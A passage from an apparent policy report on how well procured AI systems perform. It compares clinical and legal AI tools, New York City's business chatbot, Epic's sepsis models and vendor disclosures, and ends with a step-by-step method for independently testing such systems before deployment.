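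In the July 2026 version, four clinical products made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and 20 general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. Giving no advice would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. Most severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an urgent test. The grader often counted advice as missing when it was implied but not stated, so the percentages don't estimate how often patients would come to harm.

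| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the clinical questions | NYU's version of GPT | OpenEvidence | Stanford consultations |
| Clinical products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS, Glass Health |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
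| How questions reached the clinical products | Typed in by hand | Automated connection | Automated connection |
| Better performers | General models | Clinical product | Clinical products |

The July test is the strongest of the three. Several of its researchers have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind, which would give them a reason to favour general models, yet the clinical products performed better. The clinical products still led when the researchers instructed every system to give complete advice, even though this improved the general models' answers and worsened the clinical products'.

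The row on how questions reached the products may matter more than it seems. Wu and colleagues also typed the 100 original cases into several clinical products by hand, and every product tested both ways scored lower when the cases were entered by hand. The hand tests took place about a month before the July tests, and the team had shared the results with the companies, so the products may have improved in between. But if the automated version is better than the one doctors see on screen, the July results overstate how well the products perform for doctors. The four companies had also chosen to take part. UpToDate's assistant was not included, and its owner says it considers each research request carefully.

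The differences among the four were too small to be statistically significant, but companies still promoted rankings in their marketing. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*, announced that Doximity had outperformed OpenEvidence. Two weeks later, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranked AMBOSS first.

So the older pattern of products failing to beat simple alternatives does not clearly recur here. *Battle of the Bots*, an earlier test of 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, was less decisive. OpenEvidence tied for first with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close behind.

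### What an exam score leaves out

An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one correct answer, whereas a doctor at work has to decide which facts matter and may want a source more than an opinion. Suppose a doctor needs the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. A general model and a clinical assistant both give the right number and would score equally on an exam, but the assistant links to the guideline, so the doctor can check the dose in seconds. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups like this and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A hospital buying a tool for lookups would learn little about it from a test made up of difficult cases.

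The format of a test can also create errors. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. The test required a multiple-choice answer after a single message. According to Kucharski, OpenAI reran it with free-form replies, and the replies requested more information in over 80% of the apparent failures. OpenAI was retesting its own product, but researchers at Macquarie University reached a similar conclusion. The rerun weakens the 51.6% figure but does not prove the product safe, because requesting more information is not the same as sending someone to hospital.

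A hospital buys an AI tool mainly to improve its doctors' decisions. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors who used it still scored below leading models working alone, largely because they left out good advice it had given them. A slightly less accurate tool whose advice doctors can check and trust might therefore help patients more, but none of the three comparisons measured this.

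### Older models inside newer products

A specialist product can also fall behind because of *version lag*, when a contract or security approval ties it to one model while general users move to a newer one. The choice of model matters, since the worst general model in the July test made severe errors almost three times as often as the best.

A product built on an older model is not always worse. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, a medical assistant for patients that runs on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In 150 simulated consultations in Polish, each system had to question the patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan.

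| | Correct main diagnosis | Treatment score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 62.9 |
| Eight doctors | 57.0% | 61.2 |

Doctorina did better than a newer model from the company that supplies its underlying models, and the differences between Doctorina and Kimi K3 could be due to chance. Doctorina's instructions and its division of the work among specialised components may have made up for its older models. However, most of the researchers work for Doctorina's maker. They also did not test o3 or GPT-5 alone, or Doctorina with a newer model. Without those tests, nobody can tell how much the added software improved Doctorina's performance or how much the older models reduced it.

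Buyers often can't check for version lag. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so Feng and colleagues could only record the date they used it. The comparisons also become outdated quickly, because developers have released stronger general models since these tests.

### Retrieval and legal research tools

Clinical and legal products usually rely on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and the model writes an answer based on what it finds. This gives the reader sources to check, but a poor search can supply the wrong ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested this on questions that a model had answered wrongly without help. The model answered 79% correctly when given the abstract of the right article, 23% when given three abstracts from a search of PubMed (a medical database),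 and 10% when given a random abstract. The test was harsh because the search results excluded the right article. It also left out questions the model had already answered correctly, so it could not show how often bad sources spoil a good answer.

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's references and confirmed none as invented, but did not test whether the references supported the product's answers.

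In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, compared legal research tools with GPT-4. LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as free of "hallucinations", meaning facts or sources that a model makes up. The researchers asked about 200 legal questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. The legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but far more often than buyers might have expected from the advertising. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline because it had no documents to search.

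A later test suggests that the gap has narrowed. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI compared three other legal research products with ChatGPT, which could search the web. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. The test did not include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, so it was not a retest of the products in the Stanford study.

The Stanford study also shows that restricting a tool's sources can lower its score for a good reason. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on guidance written by its publisher's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions. No answer is safer than a false one, because a lawyer will look elsewhere for a missing answer but may put a false one in a court filing. But the tool still hallucinated in about 17% of its answers, so the restriction did not make it safer than Lexis+ AI, which hallucinated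 no more often and answered far more of the questions.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to tell business owners about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. In March 2024, The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

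The city had the correct rules on its own websites, so the relevant baseline was an ordinary search of those pages or a call to the city's helpline. The Markup's examples show serious errors, but they do not establish an error rate or whether the model, the search or the instructions caused the errors. A general model might have made the same mistakes. But a café owner is less able than a doctor or lawyer to spot a wrong answer, and has more reason to trust an answer from the city government. On questions like these, a bot that only linked to the relevant page would have served users better, even though it would have scored lower for helpfulness.

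The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would scrap it to save money. He called it unusable and put its cost at about half a million dollars.

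## Purchasing incentives, validation failures and hidden objectives compared

New York City kept its chatbot online for almost two years after journalists showed that it was telling people to break the law. Why the chatbot gave wrong answers and why the city kept it are separate questions, and an explanation that answers one may not answer the other. Most of the earlier cases raise both questions.

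The *purchasing* explanation is that public bodies choose systems for their price, convenience or reputation, so suppliers gain little by making them accurate. The *validation* explanation is that someone tested the system badly, or on the wrong people, and believed the result. The *hidden objective* explanation is that the system served an aim its users did not know about.

### What vendors disclosed on 39 fact sheets

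The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, publishes a fact sheet for AI vendors to complete. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

Twenty-one of the 39 sheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a city had no common test for comparing two products.

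Vendors were more open about what their products were for. Sixteen sheets got the top mark on a three-point scale for explaining intended uses and limits. Several vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit, such as a 70–90% cut in the time needed to write a report. The coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. The coalition's review mainly checks that the answers are complete, so a vague answer can pass.

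Marketing only partly explains the gaps. Vendors also feared that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they told a government. Some had built their products on another company's language model and didn't know what data it was trained on. This justifies an incomplete answer about training data but not about performance, because a vendor can test its finished product without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

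The sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues describe are mostly for office tools, such as chatbots and software that reviews permit applications, so vendors of risk scores may disclose more or less. A missing result doesn't prove that a product is inaccurate or untested, but a city that relied on the sheets would often have had no evidence of accuracy. The researchers recommend using the sheets to start a conversation with the vendor and getting evidence of quality from other sources, such as independent audits or pilots.

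### Purchases that skip review

A disclosure form helps only if someone asks the vendor to fill it in. Johnson and colleagues concluded from interviews in seven US cities that cities get most of their AI through routes such as small purchases and free subscriptions rather than competitive bidding. Cities exempt cheap purchases from review because they treat price as a guide to risk. This works for office furniture, but a free model can harm residents as much as an expensive one. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology for free.

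Cities can also acquire AI without buying it, when vendors add AI features to software the cities already use. Staff in several cities struggled to switch these features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI note-taker made staff uncomfortable.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, but its power varied. In one city, a vendor told an official that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", and the official turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Some vendors also refused to report accuracy for each demographic group.

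Even when vendors supply a performance figure, buyers may not know how to judge it. A privacy specialist whose department asked vendors for a statistic called R-squared wondered how anyone there would know whether the answer was good. In another city, a supplier of gunshot detectors provided neither test results nor advice on how to get them, so staff had to invent their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating systems themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job, even though vendors have an obvious reason to leave out bad results.

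### Models bundled with hospital records

Hospitals are usually better equipped to test a model than city governments are, because they keep detailed records of what happened to each patient. But their models often come with the record system. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and 74% of those used models from their record vendor. Hospitals with an Epic record system were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar hospitals. Many also used models from other companies or built their own, so bundling has not shut out alternatives.

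Bundling still weakens a hospital's bargaining position. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's record system covers 54.9% of US acute care hospital beds. It estimates that switching systems costs a large health system between hundreds of millions of dollars and more than $1 billion, so no hospital will leave over a weak sepsis alert. A hospital could switch off the alert and buy a rival's, but the rival would need access to Epic's data. One company, CureIS, has sued Epic, alleging that Epic makes customers replace other firms' products with its own. Epic disputes this, and the case was still open in March 2026.

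Epic's defenders reply that hospitals choose it freely after long evaluations and rate it highly, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that this argument has merit. But choosing a record system for its billing, records and support does not mean a hospital has evaluated the sepsis model that comes with it. Healthcare Innovation reported that the researchers who ran the 2021 Michigan test blamed the model's spread on easy integration and loose federal regulation.

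Epic has also paid customers to adopt its products. STAT found in 2021 that health systems had received up to $1 million for adopting Epic's predictive algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The grant programme continues. Epic gave $748,000 to New York City's public hospitals in 2025 (*64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) and $755,000 to FMOL Health in Louisiana in 2026 (*87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*, Becker's Hospital Review). These grants reward best practices and the latest features, and the published criteria don't mention predictive models. The payments give hospitals a reason to adopt what Epic offers, but there is no evidence that any hospital kept a model for the money when it knew the model was weak.

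Secrecy probably matters less in hospitals than critics suggest. Epic told MedCity News (2021) that hospital administrators could see the sepsis model's full formula. Even without the formula, a hospital can check the model by comparing past scores with what happened to the patients. Secrecy does make it harder to compare products before buying and to work out why one fails. Epic also said that the Michigan study had ignored the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If so, any hospital that switched the model on without that work skipped a step Epic considered necessary.

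### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals say they test their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent national figures, from a 2024 survey. The percentages below are of hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
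|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy had risen from 63% a year earlier. The survey asked about checks on the hospital's own data (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*), so reading the vendor's materials should not count.

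The survey results call for caution because only 51% of hospitals responded, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may have chosen the models. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean anything from a careful silent run to a quick look at a dashboard. None of the three checks compares the model with a simpler method. A hospital could have answered "yes" after confirming that Epic's deterioration index had an AUROC of about 0.80, without learning that a paper checklist might do better.

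Chang and colleagues also found that hospitals using the leading record vendor were more likely than others to report local testing, the opposite of what we would expect if bundling simply made buyers careless. Those hospitals tend to be larger and belong to hospital groups, which may explain the difference.

### Why a buyer might skip the test

Accuracy is hard to judge from everyday use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how well a model's probabilities match outcomes across all patients. A nurse may notice many false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert. Measuring accuracy takes an analyst, months of records and an agreed definition of the outcome.

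The buyer pays for testing, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Let *T* be the cost of a test, *p* the chance that the system is useless, *B* the buyer's loss if it is, and *H* everyone else's loss. A test that is always right saves the buyer money only when *pB* is greater than *T*, but it is worth doing for society whenever *p*(*B* + *H*) is greater than *T*.

Suppose a benefits office thinks a fraud detector has a one-in-four chance of being useless, and testing it would cost $60,000. A useless detector would waste $100,000 of the office's money and cost wrongly accused claimants $2 million in lost income and legal fees.

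- Expected saving for the office: 0.25 × $100,000 = $25,000
- Expected saving for everyone: 0.25 × $2,100,000 = $525,000

A manager who considers only the office's budget will skip the test, although it would save almost nine times its cost. The incentive was worse in Michigan, because the penalties went into the agency's own fund.

Suppliers can also avoid the consequences of a system's mistakes. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, Epic's contracts contain hold-harmless clauses that shield it from responsibility when software defects harm patients. When a system's mistakes harm the people using it, they can sometimes protect themselves. Plainfield's officers would have wasted patrol time on bad forecasts, and they ignored the maps. Michigan's claimants did not have that option when they received demands for repayment.

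Buyers may also wait for one another to test a system. Hundreds of hospitals had the same sepsis model, and a published test at any one of them would have been useful to the others, so each could save money by leaving the work to another hospital. The test was done by researchers at a university hospital, who had the skills and a professional reason to publish.

Good suppliers could in principle solve the problem by proving that their products work, but proof helps them only if buyers can recognise it. Most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed favoured more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set them apart from competitors. But when every vendor tests on its own private data, one that accurately reports 80% looks worse than one that inflates its result to 95%.

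This reasoning fits what city staff and vendors say, but it is less well established than the test results. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar products sold to buyers who do and don't insist on testing.

### The cases side by side

The table includes systems that did well and Amsterdam's Smart Check, which city staff built. Figures between 0.5 and 1 are AUROCs. A dagger (†) means that people with a stake in the result, such as the maker, the buyer or a competitor, ran or helped run the test.

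| System | Claim | Later result | Baseline | Most likely cause of the result | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | About 0.70 | 65% correct | Two-input formula: 67% correct | Little useful information in the records | Both methods on the same defendants |
| PredPol software, Plainfield | Burglaries down 50% elsewhere | Under 0.5% of forecasts correct | Map of last year's crimes: not tested | Too little crime to forecast | Silent run alongside that map |
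| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.62–0.63 | Model based mainly on vital signs: 0.60 | Target based on billing codes and treatment | Silent run using scores from before treatment |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | Version 1: 0.65–0.84 | New target, new method, local tuning | The same silent run |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.81† | NEWS checklist: 0.83 | Probably its inputs | Both scores on the same patients |
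| eCART | Better than NEWS | 0.90† | NEWS checklist: 0.83 | More inputs, including changes over time | Both scores on the same patients |
| Impact Pro | Predicts cost | Did so, but understated Black patients' illness | Model trained on illness | Cost used as a proxy for need | Scores against health records, by race |
| Practice Fusion pain alert | Follows national guidelines | Left out key advice on opioids | CDC guidance | Sponsor's concealed aim | Menu checked against the guidance |
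| Rapid Safety Feedback | No deaths in one county for three years | No fall in severe maltreatment in a statewide launch | Standard casework | Very rare outcome, faulty data | Share of children harmed at each score |
| Chile's child alert | 0.94 for separation | Caught 5–25% of deaths, depending on age† | Logistic regression: 0.93 for separation | Separation used as a proxy for harm | Scores against injuries and deaths |
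| Colorado screening tool | 0.76 | Slightly less harm to children† | Staff without the tool | Helped staff with difficult cases | Randomised trial |
| MiDAS | Claimants committed fraud | 85% of automated findings reversed† | Findings with staff involved: 44% reversed | Rules that treated mismatches as fraud | Staff check of 100 findings |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | 50% better than random | Close to guessing | Random checks: 21% found violations | Labels from selective past checks | Test on randomly chosen recipients |
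| Smart Check | 20% better than caseworkers | No better† | Caseworkers | Probably labels from past investigations | Live pilot |
| OpenEvidence | 100% on a licensing exam | Lost one comparison, won two† | General language models | Depends on the questions and graders | Questions from the buyer's own doctors |
| New York City chatbot | Explains city rules | Advised illegal acts | City web pages: not tested | Unknown | Questions with known answers |

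The fifth column is partly judgment, because few of these studies varied one feature at a time. Comparing cases that share some features but not others gives a better idea of the causes.

### What caused the poor results

Purchasing is probably not the only cause, because models that nobody was selling also disappointed, including the English councils' models, the Fragile Families entries and Amsterdam's Smart Check.

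Purchased systems should also have done consistently badly, but eCART and Colorado's screening tool seem to have beaten their baselines.

Epic's second sepsis model was clearly better than its first, so the company's market power, bundling and contracts did not prevent it from building a good model.

Published criticism may have helped prompt Epic to change its sepsis model. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in June 2022, a year after the Michigan test appeared, Epic said it had changed the model to make it more accurate and its alerts more meaningful. Version 2 dropped the billing codes that the Michigan researchers had criticised. Epic may have planned the change before the criticism, so the timing doesn't prove a connection.

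The study of Impact Pro provides the clearest evidence about any single cause. Changing only what a model predicted, from cost to illness, nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group.

Poor validation explains only why people believed overstated claims. This explanation fits Epic's first sepsis model and Smart Check, which performed worse in later use than in early tests. It fits the deterioration index less well, because outside tests have broadly confirmed Epic's figure. The problem there was that hospitals needed to know whether the index beat NEWS, which they could not determine from Epic's AUROC.

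A hidden objective should be distinguishable from other causes of failure, because a system built for another purpose should be good at that purpose. Of these cases, only Practice Fusion's alert clearly had a concealed aim, and doctors who received it prescribed more of the sponsor's type of drug. Impact Pro predicted spending well, but its maker had disclosed that aim. COMPAS, Plainfield's forecasts and Rotterdam's model show no comparable success at anything else, although few people have looked for it. MiDAS did bring in penalties, but faulty data and crude rules are enough to explain its false accusations.

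Purchasing can still cause poor results directly when a buyer chooses a product that doesn't suit the job. Plainfield bought crime forecasts for a city with too little crime to forecast, and a hospital that needed to find sick patients bought a product that predicted their costs. Both buyers would have found the problem before any testing if they had asked what the product predicted and how often that outcome occurred locally.

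### What kept the problems hidden

Purchasing does more to explain why poor systems stayed in use. Amsterdam's Smart Check and Rotterdam's fraud model were probably about equally weak, but Amsterdam had decided in advance how to judge its model and dropped it after a short pilot. Rotterdam used its model for years without checking whether it beat older methods.

Building a model in-house did not guarantee the discipline Amsterdam showed, since Rotterdam's own staff were in charge of their model for most of that time. Using contractors does not prevent good testing either, since a Colorado county bought its tool from an outside research centre and still ran a randomised trial.

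In some cases the buyer had evidence but did not act on it or publish it. The institutions that commissioned the audit of Chile's model did not release the report. Practice Fusion and its sponsor closely tracked the alert's effect on prescriptions, but they did so to increase sales. A test protects the public only if the result reaches someone who wants the system to work for the public and has the power to stop its use.

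The causes of poor performance partly overlap with the reasons nobody notices it. If buyers never detect a weak model, its supplier has little reason to improve it, so careless purchasing can lower quality over time. Even a better model may reach users slowly, and many organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model four years after the Michigan test.

### Selection bias among the cases

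These cases do not show how often procured systems fail, because they are not a random sample. Journalists have more reason to request records about a system that seems unfair or useless than about one that works. A false accusation of fraud can lead to a lawsuit that makes internal documents public, whereas a correct sepsis alert is routine. As a result, the well-known cases look worse than the average system.

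Other pressures cause failures to be underreported. A hospital that finds a model useless may switch it off and tell nobody. Vendors have little reason to publish poor results, and the many systems that nobody tests can't appear in a list of failures. It is not clear which bias is stronger.

A partial remedy is to collect every published test of one company's products, whatever the result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) did this for Epic's predictive models, using 22 studies published between January 2018 and August 2025. The table compares Epic's own AUROCs with the combined results of outside tests.

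| Epic model | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

All five models did worse in outside tests than Epic had reported, but the gap was negligible for the deterioration model and small for the readmission model. The sepsis model is well known partly because its gap was large, so treating it as typical of Epic's products would be misleading. A sixth model, which predicts death in intensive care, scored 0.89 in its only outside test, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported.

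Some of the larger gaps may be due to which patients were studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, who are probably harder to rank because so many are gravely ill. In the third, of adults aged 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

Patel and colleagues suspect that unfavourable studies are less likely to be published, so the true gaps may be larger. They also excluded studies that did not report an AUROC, which could have the same effect. The sample covers only one vendor and only models that someone chose to test, so it can't represent the products sold to courts or benefit offices.

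The averages also hide wide differences between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, version 1 of the sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, with the two lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. A favourable report from one hospital and an unfavourable one from another could therefore both be accurate. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before using it in care.

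## How to test a system independently before deployment

The silent run on local cases that Patel and colleagues recommend to hospitals is one step in a longer test. The full test should show whether the version of a system that an agency would deploy leads to better decisions on that agency's cases than it could make without the system. The table lists the steps in order, each with a problem it exposed or could have exposed.

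| Step | Problem it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision and the outcome that matters | Plainfield bought crime forecasts for a city with about one relevant crime a day |
| 2. Compare the model's target with that outcome | Impact Pro predicted costs, but hospitals needed to find illness |
| 3. Set pass marks and a stopping rule | Rotterdam used its model for about four years without comparing it with older methods |
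| 4. Fix the version | The two versions of Epic's sepsis model differ widely in accuracy |
| 5. Choose the baselines | COMPAS did no better than age and prior convictions |
| 6. Cut off the data at the moment of decision | Epic's first sepsis model picked up doctors' suspicions |
| 7. Run the system silently on local cases | Most of MiDAS's automated fraud findings were wrong |
| 8. Compare methods at equal numbers of flags | Epic's deterioration index raised more alerts than NEWS and caught fewer cases |
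| 9. Check calibration and subgroups | Rapid Safety Feedback gave 369 children a 100% probability of death or serious harm |
| 10. Pilot the system with staff | Smart Check lost its advantage over caseworkers |
| 11. Retest after updates | OpenEvidence has no public version number, so users can't tell when it changes |

### What to settle before seeing any results

The evaluator should describe the decision by stating who makes it, when, and what they hope to achieve. A benefits office might write: "Each Monday, two investigators choose 20 claims to check, in order to find people who knowingly gave false information." Under this description, a mismatch in wage records is not enough to count as fraud, and the system must flag 20 claims a week. The evaluator should also count how often the outcome occurred locally last year, because rare outcomes are hard to flag reliably.

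It may turn out that no model suits the decision. Coston and colleagues criticise the use of checklists to confirm that a team has completed every step before release, because this treats release as a given. They would rather the team discuss whether a model is appropriate in that setting at all.

The supplier then has to name the recorded outcome that its model predicts. Often nobody records the outcome that matters, such as reoffending or abuse, so the model predicts a proxy and the evaluator needs a second measure to check it against. The developers of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool trained it to predict removal from the family. According to Coston and colleagues, they showed that its scores also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. The second measure should not share the proxy's flaws. Checking predictions of re-arrest against reconvictions would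 prove little, because both depend on whom the police arrest.

The next step is to set pass marks. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), which the UK government published for children's social care, advises councils to set their criteria for success before the evaluation starts and to measure how accurate the current process is. A hospital alert, for example, might have to catch at least as many cases as NEWS with 20% fewer alerts, and its sensitivity might have to be no more than ten percentage points lower for any major group of patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing such plans in advance to prevent "performance hacking". They review 32 measures of performance, and a supplier who can choose among them after the evaluation will usually find one that makes its product look good.

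A stopping rule specifies which results will end the project and who will end it. Its purpose is to ensure that a disappointing pilot leads to a decision, as one did in Amsterdam, rather than to another year of adjustments.

Fixing the version means recording the software release, the inputs, the alert threshold and any local tuning, and getting the supplier to leave them unchanged until the test is over. If a language-model product has no version number, the evaluator can ask it the same set of questions on the first and last days of the test and compare the answers. A language model's answers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the evaluator should ask each question several times on both days.

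Four baselines cover most purchases:

- Random selection shows whether the scores contain any information at all.
- Current practice shows whether the purchase would improve anything.
- A model with two or three inputs shows whether the product's complexity adds accuracy.
- A public checklist, where one exists, shows whether a free tool would do.

An analyst can build a small model from last year's records with ordinary logistic regression, but must test it on later records. Every method being compared must score the same people. Van Calster and colleagues warn against comparing models on results from different datasets, as buyers do when they compare performance figures in vendors' brochures.

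Current practice is the hardest baseline to measure, because staff usually record a yes or no instead of a score. The evaluator can have the system flag as many cases as staff flagged in the same month, then have someone check every case on either list without knowing whether staff or the system flagged it. That person should also check a random sample of cases on neither list to estimate how many true cases both methods missed.

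### From old records to a silent run

The test can start with old records, which are cheap and already contain the outcomes. For each case, the evaluator deletes everything that staff entered after the moment of decision, even if they observed it earlier. If a nurse examines a patient at noon but types up the findings at three, a system running at one o'clock would not have had them.

Old records can't show how a system will perform on today's data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted from images whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed. Its AUROC had been 0.90, but in a silent run it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, the proportions of left and right kidneys affected, and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. Those further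 sets are essential because a team that repairs a model using one set of cases has to test the repair on another.

During a silent run, the scores must stay out of the records that staff read. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that this stage should include deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. In US hospitals, a silent run typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the review board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

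Too few silent trials are published. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have paid less attention to this stage than to building models or running clinical trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the international project CANAIRI is preparing guidance, and its leader, Associate Professor McCradden, wants silent trials to be mandatory for medical AI.

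Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position can leave its old alert on and run the new one silently beside it. The comparison will then somewhat favour the old alert if it prompts clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of sepsis.

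### How many cases a test needs

A test on too few cases can fail a good system or pass a bad one. The usual remedy is to decide how precise the answer must be and work backwards. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than 0.1 wide, which means an estimate within about five percentage points either way. For sensitivity *S* and interval width *w*:

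True cases needed = *S*(1 − *S*) / (*w* / 3.92)²

Estimating a sensitivity near 60% to within five points either way, with 95% confidence, requires about 369 true cases (0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0255², where 0.0255 is the standard error). Dividing by the base rate gives the number of encounters the system has to score, which is roughly 11,200 at the 3.3% rate of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study. A margin of ten points either way requires only a quarter as many, about 93 true cases or 2,800 encounters.

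An agency can learn what share of its flags are wrong well before it learns what share of cases the system misses. By the same method, estimating a PPV near 20% to within five percentage points takes 246 flags, which a sepsis alert with 60% sensitivity would produce in about 2,500 encounters.

A small sample is enough to justify stopping a system that fails badly. If Michigan had checked 100 of MiDAS's automated fraud findings and found 85 wrong, the margin of error would have been only about seven percentage points.

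Calibration usually needs the most data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated how many patients were needed to test a model that predicts which Covid-19 patients will deteriorate. Estimating AUROC precisely required 347 patients, while estimating calibration precisely required 949. They also simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from about zero to 30%. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 or 200 true cases. Riley and colleagues accept it as a starting point but not as a substitute for the calculation, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting.

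A comparison of two methods is more precise when both score the same people. Suppose each method catches about 60% of 369 true cases, and the two disagree on a fifth of those cases. The margin of error on the difference between their catch rates is then about five percentage points. It would be about seven if each method had scored a separate group of 369 true cases.

### Weighing true cases against false alarms

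Comparing methods at equal numbers of flags is not always enough. The evaluator needs another measure when the number of flags can vary, or when the question is whether any of the methods is worth using. Van Calster and colleagues recommend *net benefit*:

Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of true cases flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, and *N* is the number of people scored. The value of *p* reflects how the agency weighs false alarms against true cases. At *p* = 0.1, each false alarm has a weight of 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true case. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero.

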